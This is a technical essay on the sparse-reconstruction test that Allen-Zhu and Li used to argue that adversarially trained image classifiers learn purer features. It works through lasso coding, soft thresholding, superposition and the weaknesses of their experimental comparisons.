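# Sparse reconstruction as a test of how pure and interpretable a network's features are

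## Features, purity and the idea of rebuilding an input from few parts

Sparse reconstruction tests what a layer of a neural network has learned by rebuilding an image from the layer's learned patterns and counting how many are needed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, applied the test to image classifiers and reported that rebuilding an image took fewer patterns from networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs than from ordinarily trained ones. They read the result as support, "to some extent", for the broader claim that such training makes the patterns inside a network purer, meaning that each one is closer to a single thing in the data.

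The claim matters for interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so someone has to find that out after training. Pure patterns would make this easier, because a person could hope to give each one a single name.

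### Weights, activations and features

A layer consists of units. Each unit has a weight vector w, a list of numbers that training adjusts and that then stays fixed. The input x, for instance an image written out as a list of pixel values, is a vector with the same number of entries. The unit multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. It then subtracts a threshold b and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

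activation = max(⟨w, x⟩ − b, 0)

The activation is the value that the unit takes for this one input. Weights belong to the network, while activations change with every image.

A weight vector w also shows what its unit responds to. Among all inputs of the same magnitude, the one that points in the same direction as w has the largest inner product with it, so w works as a template. In a first layer, this template can be viewed directly. AlexNet, a convolutional network, applies each small pattern of weights (a filter) at many positions across the image. In the version that Allen-Zhu and Li trained, a first-layer filter has 3 × 11 × 11 weights and can be displayed as a colour patch 11 pixels square. They therefore call the weight vectors of a hidden layer its features.

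Most later work on interpretability uses the word "feature" differently. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes features as properties of the input that appear as directions in activation space, which has one axis for each unit of the layer. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept, and that changing that activation change the network's behaviour accordingly. In both traditions a feature is typically a direction that a layer has learned, but they require different evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li count a weight vector as a feature as soon as training has produced it, whether or not it corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

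### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Allen-Zhu and Li devised their test to compare networks trained in two ways, which differ in their use of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a natural input with a small change computed to fool the network. Microsoft Research's summary of the work shows a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "panda" with 82% confidence. When a faint pattern of coloured noise is added, the classifier labels it a papillon dog with more than 99% confidence.

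Adversarial training uses such inputs to train the network. For each training image x, an attack algorithm searches for a change δ, no larger than a fixed radius τ, that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Training then updates the network on x + δ with the correct label. Because each update changes the network, the attack computes new perturbations for the next round. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained only on unaltered data is called clean-trained.

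Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but substantially reduces it on unaltered images. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The clean-trained network classified 93.9% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% under each of four attacks. Adversarial training against the mildest pixel-wise attack, which may shift each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, raised accuracy under that attack to 61.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 82.3%. Training against an attack that limits the total size of the change instead gave 42.3% accuracy under that attack and 64.3% on unaltered images. A robust network is therefore noticeably worse at classifying ordinary images, so any comparison of its features with those of a clean-trained network is between networks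 that differ in accuracy as well as robustness.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute adversarial examples to the features a network learns. They proved that, for a two-layer network on a certain kind of artificial data, clean training leaves the network open to attack even with unlimited training examples. Overfitting, which many earlier theories blamed, therefore cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since it results from having too few training samples for the number of dimensions.

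### What purity means

On their account, clean training gives each feature a large useful part and a small contaminating part, which is a dense mixture of many other causes. Adversarial training mostly removes the contamination and keeps the existing features rather than learning a new set. The weight vector of a typical unit should therefore keep most of its direction, with a cosine of perhaps 0.8 between its versions before and after adversarial training. Its cosine with its random starting point should stay below about 0.2.

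Allen-Zhu and Li visualized what a unit deep inside a ResNet responds to by starting from a random image and changing its pixels in 2,000 small steps, each of which raised the unit's activation. After clean training, one unit produced a brightly coloured tangle that they label "car + mixtures". After adversarial training, the same unit produced what they label a "pure car". Another unit changed from a horse with mixtures to a pure horse.

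An image that excites a deep unit depends on every layer below that unit, so a cleaner picture could come from cleaner lower layers. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a whole network adversarially and froze everything below the layer being studied. They then reset that layer and those above it to random weights, trained them on clean data, and finally trained them adversarially. Because the lower layers were fixed, the change in the pictures from a tangle to a car has to come from the layer being studied.

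Calling the second car purer is still a judgement by eye. A pattern could look clean to a person and still combine several things, or look like noise and correspond to exactly one. Purity here means the degree to which a feature corresponds to one underlying cause in the data rather than a mixture of several. Mixtures also differ in kind. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic unit as one that responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influences behaviour related to each, whereas the contaminated car unit has one strong response and many faint ones. Both are impure, but a measure that detects one kind of impurity may not detect the other.

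### Sparse coding and the true causes of an image

To speak of "one underlying cause" is to assume that images have causes one can count. The assumption comes from sparse coding. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that a small number of descriptors out of a large set can represent any given natural image. They wrote an image I as a weighted sum of basis functions:

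I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The full set of functions φ is a dictionary, each φ is an atom, and the list of coefficients a, most of them near zero, is the code for that image. Every image uses the same dictionary but has its own code.

Olshausen and Field used an algorithm to find the dictionary. It minimised the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows when many coefficients are active at once. One of the penalties they tried was the sum of the absolute coefficients, which the lasso, the regression method behind the later test, also uses to make reconstructions sparse. They trained 192 functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The resulting functions were small, localised, oriented patterns, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

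Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from parts they had chosen, and it recovered those parts even when the parts overlapped. Searching for a sparse code can therefore find sparse causes that really exist, at least in such simple cases. They also compared the learned dictionary with its random starting state under the same penalty. The learned functions gave much sparser codes, with a coefficient kurtosis of 20 against 7.0 for the random functions. Kurtosis is high when most values sit near zero and a few lie far out. Olshausen and Field attributed the random functions' positive kurtosis to the penalty, which produces some sparseness whatever the dictionary contains.

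Allen-Zhu and Li turned the conjecture into a model of where data come from. Each input x arises as

x = Mz + ξ

where the columns of M are the true causes, z states how much of each cause is present, and ξ is noise. M is thus a dictionary that nature supplies, and z is the true code. Most entries of z are zero. If the input has d dimensions, the number of non-zero entries is of order k, with k at most d^0.499, slightly below the square root of d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so, ignoring constant factors, the model would allow about 55 active causes out of 3,072. In the main version M has exactly as many columns as the input has dimensions, all at right angles to one another. The right angles serve a purpose: if training still produces mixed features, overlap between the causes cannot be to blame.

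Purity now has an exact meaning. Because the columns of M span the whole space at right angles, every weight vector has a unique breakdown

w = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c_dM_d, with c_j = ⟨M_j, w⟩

and w is perfectly pure when only one of the coefficients c_j differs from zero. For a network trained on photographs nobody can compute these coefficients, since nobody knows M. Allen-Zhu and Li had to go about it indirectly. They put the layer's own weight vectors in the place of M and measured how few of them an image needs. Features that matched the true causes should permit a reconstruction about as sparse as z.

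The inference depends on how well the sparse coding model fits real data. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), a later theoretical paper, names sparse coding as a key assumption of feature purification, because purifying the features would not benefit the network if all causes were active in every input. It leaves a better connection between sparse models and real data to future study. Allen-Zhu and Li concede that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity. The evidence is also used somewhat circularly. The Microsoft Research summary uses images rebuilt from a few AlexNet features to illustrate that real data fit the sparse coding model, while the paper it summarizes cites sparse reconstruction as a sign that the features are pure. Reading it as a sign of purity already assumes that the model fits real data.

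### Superposition and capacity

A network can also have mixed features because mixing is useful. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. It stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rarely active.

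*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose two features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand for p = 0.01. The error from this overlap, known as interference, is small as long as the features are sparse.

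Superposition offers a rival explanation for what adversarial training does. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, since each overlap between features lets an attacker disturb one through the others. Adversarial training reduced superposition, although removing it completely required training on attacks 80% as large as the input. A robust network might therefore have cleaner features because it stores fewer of them. By contrast, in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, features don't have to share dimensions, and the contamination is a useless by-product of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights.

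Researchers have not settled how far superposition explains mixed units in real networks. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units do not prove it. Shi and colleagues show why with an example of two features at right angles, each aligned with its own unit. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both, yet the features are as separate as before and no information is lost.

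The other possible explanation of a sparse reconstruction is capacity. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions and the range of functions a layer can compute. For the reconstruction test, capacity is what a set of features can express because of their number, span and arrangement, regardless of what they mean. Their span determines which inputs they can rebuild. Their number matters because a dictionary can have more elements than the input space has effective dimensions, which Olshausen and Field (1997) call overcomplete in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. With such a dictionary, an input has many possible reconstructions, and a search can pick out a sparse one.

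A dictionary with enough capacity could reconstruct inputs sparsely without having pure atoms. In the extreme case, its atoms would be the test images themselves. Each test image would then need exactly one atom, the sparsest reconstruction possible, but that atom would mix all the causes present in the image.

No trained layer is that extreme. A clean-trained network and a robust network of the same design have the same number of features in each layer, so the number of features cannot distinguish them. Their features can still differ in span and arrangement, and adversarial training changes the weights that determine both. A layer that rebuilds its inputs from few features may therefore have pure features, or it may merely be expressive.

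## How a sparse reconstruction is computed

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their test on one layer and one image at a time. The calculation has six steps:

1. Centre the image by subtracting from each of the three colour channels its own mean. Uniform brightness would otherwise use up coefficients without revealing anything about the patterns in the image.
2. Write the layer's weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. This is the dictionary, and each column is an atom.
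3. Choose a penalty λ and find the code y that minimises ‖Wy − x‖² + λ‖y‖₁, where x is the centred image.
4. Count the non-zero entries of y and divide by the number of atoms, which gives the sparsity level.
5. Record the squared error ‖Wy − x‖².
6. Repeat for many values of λ, average both numbers over all images at each value, and plot error against sparsity level. This plot is the sparsity-error curve.

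Allen-Zhu and Li used the first 100 images that the robust network classified correctly. Choosing images by one network's success could favour that network, but they report similar plots for the first 100 training images.

### The lasso objective

The reconstruction Wy is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient. ‖Wy − x‖² is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the image, and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Johnson and Corcoran (2013) point out in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders* that with λ = 0 the problem is ordinary linear regression. With the L1 penalty, it becomes the lasso, also known as sparse coding.

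Here the dictionary comes from a network already trained for another purpose, so it is fixed and only the code is unknown. Olshausen and Field instead learned their dictionary together with the codes.

Sparsity means few non-zero coefficients, but minimising their number exactly would mean searching through combinations of atoms, which is infeasible with thousands of them. The objective instead penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This keeps it convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the standard solver is therefore certain to converge to a global optimum. If the solver has run for long enough, an unlucky starting point cannot explain a difference between two networks.

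### A worked example

Take three atoms of length 1 at right angles to one another, and an image built entirely from them. Its inner products with the atoms, here called correlations, are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the atoms do not overlap, the objective splits into a separate problem for each coefficient:

(y − c)² + λ|y|

where c is the correlation. For a positive y the slope of this expression is 2(y − c) + λ, which reaches zero at y = c − λ/2. If c is smaller than λ/2, that point would lie below zero, and the minimum sits at exactly y = 0 instead. Negative correlations behave in the same way with the sign reversed. The resulting rule is soft thresholding:

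S(c) = c − λ/2 if c > λ/2
S(c) = 0 if |c| ≤ λ/2
S(c) = c + λ/2 if c < −λ/2

With λ = 0.4 the threshold is 0.2, so the correlations 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 become the code 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.09.

Most of that error comes from the penalty shrinking every coefficient it does not remove, rather than from the atom left out. Refitting the coefficients of the two chosen atoms without the penalty gives 1.0 and 0.3 and reduces the error to 0.01, so shrinkage accounts for the other 0.08. The lasso returns the shrunken code because its objective is lower, at 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45 compared with 0.01 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.53 for the refitted code.

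A penalty on squared coefficients would shrink them without setting any to zero. It divides every correlation by 1 + λ, so the same image would have the code 0.71, 0.21, 0.07. This happens because the square of a small coefficient is tiny, so removing the coefficient barely reduces the penalty, whereas a penalty on absolute values falls at the same rate all the way down to zero.

The literature uses two conventions for λ. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) uses the objective as written above, which gives a threshold of λ/2. Many other works, including *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), put a factor of ½ before the squared error, which makes the threshold λ. The same value of λ is therefore twice as strong in the second convention.

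### Overlapping atoms and the solver

The weight vectors of a trained layer generally do overlap, and then the coefficients no longer separate. Using one atom changes how much of the image remains for the others. Iterative soft thresholding deals with this by repeating two operations, which *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) calls the gradient step and the shrinkage step. The code usually starts at zero. The gradient step adjusts the code to reduce the squared error, and the shrinkage step applies soft thresholding to the result:

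y ← S(y + Wᵀ(x − Wy)/C), with threshold λ/(2C)

The vector x − Wy is the residual, the part of the image still missing from the reconstruction, and Wᵀ(x − Wy) contains the residual's inner product with every atom. The constant C must exceed the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which keeps the steps small enough for the iteration to converge. Daubechies and colleagues proved convergence for C = 1, after rescaling the problem so that this condition holds.

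In a simple example, two atoms a and b have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8, and the image equals a. The atoms' correlations with the image are 1.0 and 0.8, so b appears to matter almost as much as a. With λ = 0.4 and C = 2, the first round gives the code (0.4, 0.3), the second (0.48, 0.29) and the third (0.52, 0.25). The coefficients continue to move apart until the code settles at (0.8, 0). The residual is then 0.2a, and its inner product with b is 0.16, which is below λ/2 = 0.2, so b's coefficient stays at 0. For any dictionary, every unused atom at the solution has an inner product with the residual of at most λ/2 in absolute value.

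Stopping the solver after three rounds would have given two atoms where the solution has one. One faster version, FISTA, adds momentum to each step, but Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, found it unstable after many iterations with a small λ. A sweep therefore needs the most care at low penalties, where reconstructions use the most atoms.

### Convolutional layers

To build a whole image from the filters of a convolutional layer, the algorithm needs one coefficient for every filter at every position. It places a copy of each filter at each position, multiplies the copy by its coefficient, and adds the copies where they overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li use this operation, called transposed convolution, in place of W. The rest of the objective stays the same.

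An atom is then a filter at one position. Suppose a layer applies 64 filters at 64 positions each. The dictionary has 4,096 atoms for an image of 3,072 pixel values. A sparsity level of 4% means about 164 filter placements, not 4% of the 64 filters, so every filter may still be used in every image. Copies of one filter at neighbouring positions can also overlap heavily, which gives the solver much more to disentangle than in the two-atom example.

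The method applies most directly to a network's first layer, whose weights multiply pixel values and so can serve as pieces of an image. Weights in a deeper layer multiply the outputs of the layer below, so on their own they can rebuild only those outputs. Allen-Zhu and Li's example images come from the first layer of an adversarially trained AlexNet, with an average sparsity level of 4.05% or less.

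### The sparsity-error curve

A figure such as 4.05% means little without the error that goes with it, and both depend on λ. Here is a sweep for the three-atom example:

| λ | Code | Atoms used | Squared error | Squared error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
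| 1.0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 triples the error, even though the reconstruction uses the same two atoms. If these two points came from two networks with identical dictionaries, a reader might wrongly conclude that one had much better features. Using the same λ for both networks would not solve the problem, because one network might use fewer atoms but have a larger error, and the two points would not show which dictionary was better.

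Comparing whole curves avoids this. One dictionary does better than another at a given sparsity level if its error there is lower. If its curve is lower everywhere, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of λ. If the curves cross, each dictionary is better over part of the range. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore swept over all penalties for each network.

At one end of the curve, where λ is at least twice the largest correlation (2.0 in the example), the code is all zeros and the error equals the squared length of the image. At the other end, as λ approaches zero, the remaining error comes from the part of the image outside the span of the atoms, which no combination of them can rebuild. A dictionary could therefore look impure because its atoms span the image poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li checked for this when they rebuilt adversarial perturbations from robust features. The perturbations made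 for clean-trained networks lay almost entirely within the span, with a regression error below 0.00005 for AlexNet and below 10⁻⁹ for ResNet.

Shrinkage can exaggerate the difference between two dictionaries' curves. If the same image had correlations 1.0, 0.3 and 0 with the atoms of a second dictionary, two atoms would suffice at any positive penalty, however small, so the error at two atoms could be almost zero. With the original dictionary, that error is at least 0.03, because λ must reach 0.2 before the third atom drops out. Refitting reduces the gap from about 0.03 to 0.01. Plotting refitted errors would show how well the chosen atoms can reconstruct the image, without the effect of shrinkage. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a lasso and a sweep but no refit, so their curves presumably include shrinkage.

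### Uneven atom lengths

The penalty applies to coefficients, so it depends on how long the atoms are. Halving an atom's length doubles the coefficient it needs to make the same contribution to the image, and so doubles the penalty.

In the three-atom example, halving the second atom's length reduces its inner product with the image from 0.3 to 0.15. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so the atom drops out of the code, even though the image contains just as much of its direction as before. The reconstruction now uses one atom, and its error rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Making the third atom four times as long raises its inner product from 0.1 to 0.4 and brings it into the code. When the atoms are at right angles, an atom of length ℓ enters only if its direction accounts for more than λ/(2ℓ) of the image. This rule follows from a formula that Daubechies and colleagues give for thresholding along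 directions of different scale.

Lengthening every atom in a dictionary by the same factor does not change the curve produced by the sweep over λ, because doubling all the weights, for example, has the same effect on the reconstruction as halving λ. Differences in length within a layer do change the curve, because they alter the order in which atoms enter the reconstruction. Training can leave some weight vectors much longer than others, and the spread may differ between clean and adversarial training.

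The usual remedy is to scale every atom to length 1 before solving. Denil notes that Adam Coates and Andrew Ng imposed this constraint in their work on image encodings. Allen-Zhu and Li mention centring the images but not rescaling the filters. Without rescaling, some of the difference between two curves could come from the lengths of the features, whereas purity concerns only their directions.

### Three procedures with one name

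The phrase "sparse reconstruction" can refer to three calculations that differ in what they rebuild and in what is sparse.

| Procedure | What it rebuilds | What it rebuilds from | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lasso on the weights | The input | The layer's weight vectors | The code, solved anew for each input |
| (b) Sparse decoding | The input or its known factors | The layer's activations | The decoder, one for the whole dataset |
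| (c) Dictionary learning on activations | The activations | A dictionary learned from the activations | The code for each activation vector |

**Lasso on the weights.** In Allen-Zhu and Li's test, the lasso computes the coefficients from the weights and the image, without using the network's activations. Two layers with the same weights but different thresholds b would therefore have exactly the same sparsity-error curve, even though their activations would differ. Coefficients can also be negative, unlike activations after ReLU.

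Activations are easy to confuse with a sparse code because they resemble the result of stopping the solver early. Denil proved that if the objective has the factor ½ and the coefficients may not be negative, a single solver step of size 1 from zero gives max(⟨w, x⟩ − λ, 0), the formula for a unit with threshold λ. For whole networks, *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) shows that a forward pass is identical to a layered thresholding algorithm, which recovers an estimate of the underlying code if the input is locally sparse.

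The estimate can be poor when atoms overlap. In the two-atom example, the image contains only a, but units with weights a and b and a threshold of 0.2 have activations of 0.8 and 0.6. Using these activations as coefficients gives a squared error of 0.208, compared with 0.04 for the solved code (0.8, 0). The solver sets the coefficient of b to zero because a already accounts for b's response, a correction that a single pass through the layer doesn't make.

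A layer can classify well without this step. Denil encoded CIFAR-10 images with a dictionary made by clustering small image patches, and tested how well a linear classifier did after different numbers of solver iterations. Two of his methods classified worse after many iterations than after one. He had tuned the settings for a single iteration, which favours the one-iteration codes, but the result does show that a rough code can be good enough for classification. The lasso may therefore find a sparse code that the network never computes. Allen-Zhu and Li also plot activation sparsity, the share of units that respond to an input, for a clean-trained image classifier called WRN-28-10, but this measurement does not use the lasso.

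**Sparse decoding.** Here the activations are the starting point. Suppose someone knows a factor f for each image, such as the position of an object, and wants to predict it from the activations a of a layer. The decoder is a vector v with one coefficient per unit, and fitting it means minimising the following sum over all images n:

Σₙ (⟨v, aₙ⟩ − fₙ)² + λ‖v‖₁

Sparsity applies to v, which is the same for every image. The activations need not be sparse, since a unit that tracks position might respond to every image. If v has one non-zero entry, the factor can be read from a single unit. The target can also be the input itself. Each pixel value then has its own v, and sparsity means that few units determine that pixel. When the factors are known, the fitted decoders can be used to score how cleanly a layer separates them.

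Dictionary learning on activations reconstructs a network's activations and uses the image only to produce them. The 2025 paper *From superposition to sparse codes* gives a reason for this approach.

As *From superposition to sparse codes* explains, identifiability theory shows that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear transformation. The features may therefore lie along directions that don't match any single unit, and sparse coding can search for these directions.

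Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, applied the idea to ResNet-50, an image classifier. They took one activation vector from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped the vectors into clusters, and used the cluster centres as atoms. There were eight times as many atoms as channels in the layer. They then used a lasso to rebuild each activation vector from a few of these atoms. The objective is the same as in Allen-Zhu and Li's test, apart from the factor ½, but x is an activation vector and W contains directions the researchers extracted afterwards.

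A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and a way of computing the code at the same time. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the result. According to Johnson and Corcoran, a lasso needs a full optimisation for every input, while an autoencoder needs one pass but relies on the encoder's simple formula to produce good coefficients.

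Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained two types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of standard and robust versions of ResNet-18. One type had an L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage just as it does in the lasso. The other, TopK, keeps the k largest code entries and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids this source of shrinkage. They compared reconstruction errors at k = 8, 16 and 32, which serves the same purpose as a sweep over λ.

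The three procedures can disagree about the same layer. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two units have weight vectors that each match one cause, and both vectors are then rotated by 45 degrees within the plane they span. After the rotation, the lasso on the weights needs two atoms to reconstruct an image that contains only one of the causes. If the units are linear, a decoder for either cause also needs two units instead of one. A dictionary learned on the activations can rotate with the vectors, so its codes can stay as sparse as before.

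## The experiment with random, clean-trained and adversarially trained features

If a feature contains a faint mixture of many causes, using it to reconstruct an image adds a little of each cause, and other features have to cancel the unwanted ones. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore expected reconstructing an image to take fewer features from a robust network than from a clean-trained one. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-16 and ResNet-34.

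The experiment compared three dictionaries: one of random features, one of features from a clean-trained network, and one of features from an adversarially trained network. Lasso reconstructed the same 100 images from each dictionary, and varying its penalty gave a sparsity-error curve for each. Dictionaries from layers of the same design have the same number of atoms, so a given sparsity level corresponds to the same number of atoms on every curve. The random dictionary shows how sparse a reconstruction lasso can find when the features contain nothing learned from data.

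### Images rebuilt from robust filters

Before comparing dictionaries, Allen-Zhu and Li show examples of sparse reconstructions made with the first-layer filters of a robust AlexNet. Microsoft Research gives the average sparsity levels of the five sets of pictures as 4.05%, 2.89%, 1.90%, 1.10% and 0.44%. The pictures become greyer as the level falls because fewer atoms supply detail and the stronger penalty shrinks the remaining coefficients. Refitting those coefficients without the penalty would restore some of the contrast, so the faintest pictures probably understate how well their atoms can reconstruct the images.

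To convert these percentages into numbers of atoms, we need the size of the layer. The standard AlexNet in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* has 64 first-layer filters of 11 × 11 pixels. They move across the image four pixels at a time, and the image is padded with two extra pixels on each side. On a 32 × 32 image, each filter fits in 7 positions along each side, or 49 in all, which gives 49 × 64 = 3,136 coefficients.

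Allen-Zhu and Li used a version adapted to CIFAR-10, which has 2.47 million parameters according to Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-classification*. That total is consistent with 64 filters in the first layer, but it does not show how wide the border is, because a border adds no weights. With a border of five pixels instead of two, each filter would fit in 64 positions and the layer would have 4,096 coefficients. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the dictionary would be slightly overcomplete with a two-pixel border and overcomplete by a third with a five-pixel border.

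| Average sparsity level | Atoms used, of 3,136 | Atoms used, of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05% | 127 | 166 |
| 2.89% | 91 | 118 |
| 1.90% | 60 | 78 |
| 1.10% | 34 | 45 |
| 0.44% | 14 | 18 |

Even the densest reconstruction uses at most one coefficient for every 18 pixel values. Each filter placement covers up to 121 of the image's 1,024 pixel positions, so about 15 to 20 placements overlap at a typical position at 4.05%. At 0.44%, only about two overlap, and the picture is close to a patchwork of separate tiles.

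The sparse coding model allows roughly 55 active causes, a number that falls between the 1.90% and 1.10% rows under either count. The agreement is only loose, because the constants could be large and because a cause in the model can extend over the whole image, whereas a filter covers a patch.

These pictures show that a few robust filters can approximate a photograph, but not that they do this better than other filters, because the pictures use only filters from the robust network.

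### Robust features compared with clean-trained ones

The sparsity-error curves show that images had sparser reconstructions from robust features than from clean-trained features, as the theory predicts. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that robust features are purer "to some extent". They show a gap between the curves but give no figure for its size, such as the percentage reduction in atoms at a fixed error.

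Their written conclusion also leaves out the random features, although they plotted them. The random curve affects how to interpret the other two. If clean training already learns most of each pure feature, as the theory holds, clean-trained features should do much better than random ones and only somewhat worse than adversarially trained ones. If the clean-trained and random curves nearly coincided, either clean training would have learned little that helps reconstruct images, or the test would not detect what it had learned.

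A dictionary fitted to the images themselves, as Olshausen and Field's was, would have supplied the opposite reference point, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not include one. Their curves therefore rank the features without showing how close the better ones come to the best achievable. As an invented example, suppose that at some fixed error the clean-trained features need 6% of the atoms and the robust features 5%. Adversarial training would then have closed two thirds of the gap to a fitted dictionary of the same size that needed 4.5%, but only a fifth of the gap to one that needed 1%.

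Choosing only images that the robust network classified correctly is a smaller concern. For the ResNet-34 with 64.3% accuracy on unaltered images, finding 100 such images would take about 156, and its features could represent the 56 or so excluded images badly. This selection is unlikely to explain the results, because the curves are similar for the first 100 training images, which Allen-Zhu and Li took in order, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

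One hundred images are probably enough to compare two particular dictionaries. Both dictionaries rebuild the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between images cancels out. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because two clean-trained networks that start from different random weights end up with different filters and therefore different curves. Allen-Zhu and Li don't describe repeated runs or error estimates for the curves. For the general claim that adversarial training makes features purer, each trained pair of networks is only one observation, however many images are rebuilt. If adversarial training made no difference, the robust features would still do better in all three architectures by chance one time in eight.

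The curves also provide little evidence about deeper layers, whose weights cannot rebuild an image directly. Support for purer features there, such as the unit that changed from "car + mixtures" to "pure car", is still visual.

Sparsity levels are not comparable across architectures either. A ResNet built for CIFAR-10 usually begins with filters of 3 × 3 pixels applied at every position. With 16 of them, the dictionary would have 16,384 atoms, and a sparsity level of 1% would mean 164 filter placements, compared with 31 to 41 in AlexNet. Each placement would also cover 9 pixel positions instead of 121. A lower percentage for a ResNet would therefore not mean its features are purer than AlexNet's.

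### Adversarial perturbations rebuilt from robust features

The second half of the experiment applies the lasso to adversarial perturbations instead of images. The theory makes a separate prediction for perturbations, which follows from how a dense mixture responds to different inputs.

Suppose an image of length 1 in the sparse coding model is made of 55 active causes with random signs, out of 3,072 possible causes at right angles to one another. If the contamination in a feature points in a direction made of equal parts of all 3,072 causes, the image's inner product with that direction is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, because the image contains few of the causes and their signs partly cancel. An attacker can instead change all the causes slightly in the matching direction. A perturbation one tenth as long as the image then has an inner product of 0.1 with the contamination direction,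 more than five times the image's. The contamination therefore hardly affects the feature's response to ordinary images but lets an attacker change that response substantially with a small perturbation.

Attacks on a clean-trained network should therefore be dense, containing a little of every cause. Adversarial training removes the contamination, so an attacker has to add or remove real features, which should make the perturbation sparser. The pictures Microsoft Research published fit this account. Perturbations against clean-trained networks look like coloured noise, while those against robust networks look like blurred, greyish versions of the photographs.

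Allen-Zhu and Li tested the prediction by computing perturbations against clean-trained and adversarially trained networks, rescaling them, and reconstructing both sets of perturbations from the adversarially trained network's features. It took more features to reconstruct the perturbations against clean-trained networks.

The rescaling matters because the error depends on the vector's length. If the vector and the penalty are both halved, the lasso uses the same atoms with coefficients half as large, and the squared error falls to a quarter. Without rescaling, a shorter perturbation would appear easier to rebuild at every sparsity level, whatever it contained.

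Allen-Zhu and Li also reconstructed the perturbations from the robust features with ordinary regression, which left an error below 0.00005 for AlexNet and below 10⁻⁹ for ResNet. Given enough atoms, the features can therefore reproduce the perturbations almost exactly. This rules out the possibility that the perturbations seem dense because part of them lies outside the features' span, where adding atoms can't remove the error. It does not explain why so many atoms are necessary. Smooth filters, for example, can combine into fine-grained noise only by cancelling one another, whether or not they are pure.

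A more serious problem is that Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt both kinds of perturbation from robust features only. An attack that limits the total size of the change moves the image along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. For the first layer, this gradient has a simple form:

gradient = Wg

Here the columns of W are the first-layer features of the network under attack, and each entry of g measures how strongly the loss depends on the input to one unit. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of that network's own features, even if the attack takes several steps. With ReLU, the entry of g for an inactive unit is zero.

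A perturbation against the robust network is therefore already a sum of features in the robust dictionary, while one against the clean-trained network is a sum of clean-trained features and would have to be approximated with robust ones. This difference could make the robust network's perturbations look sparser even if neither set of features were pure. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because many units may be active, in which case the sum is not very sparse. The argument does not directly apply to attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, because these usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry.

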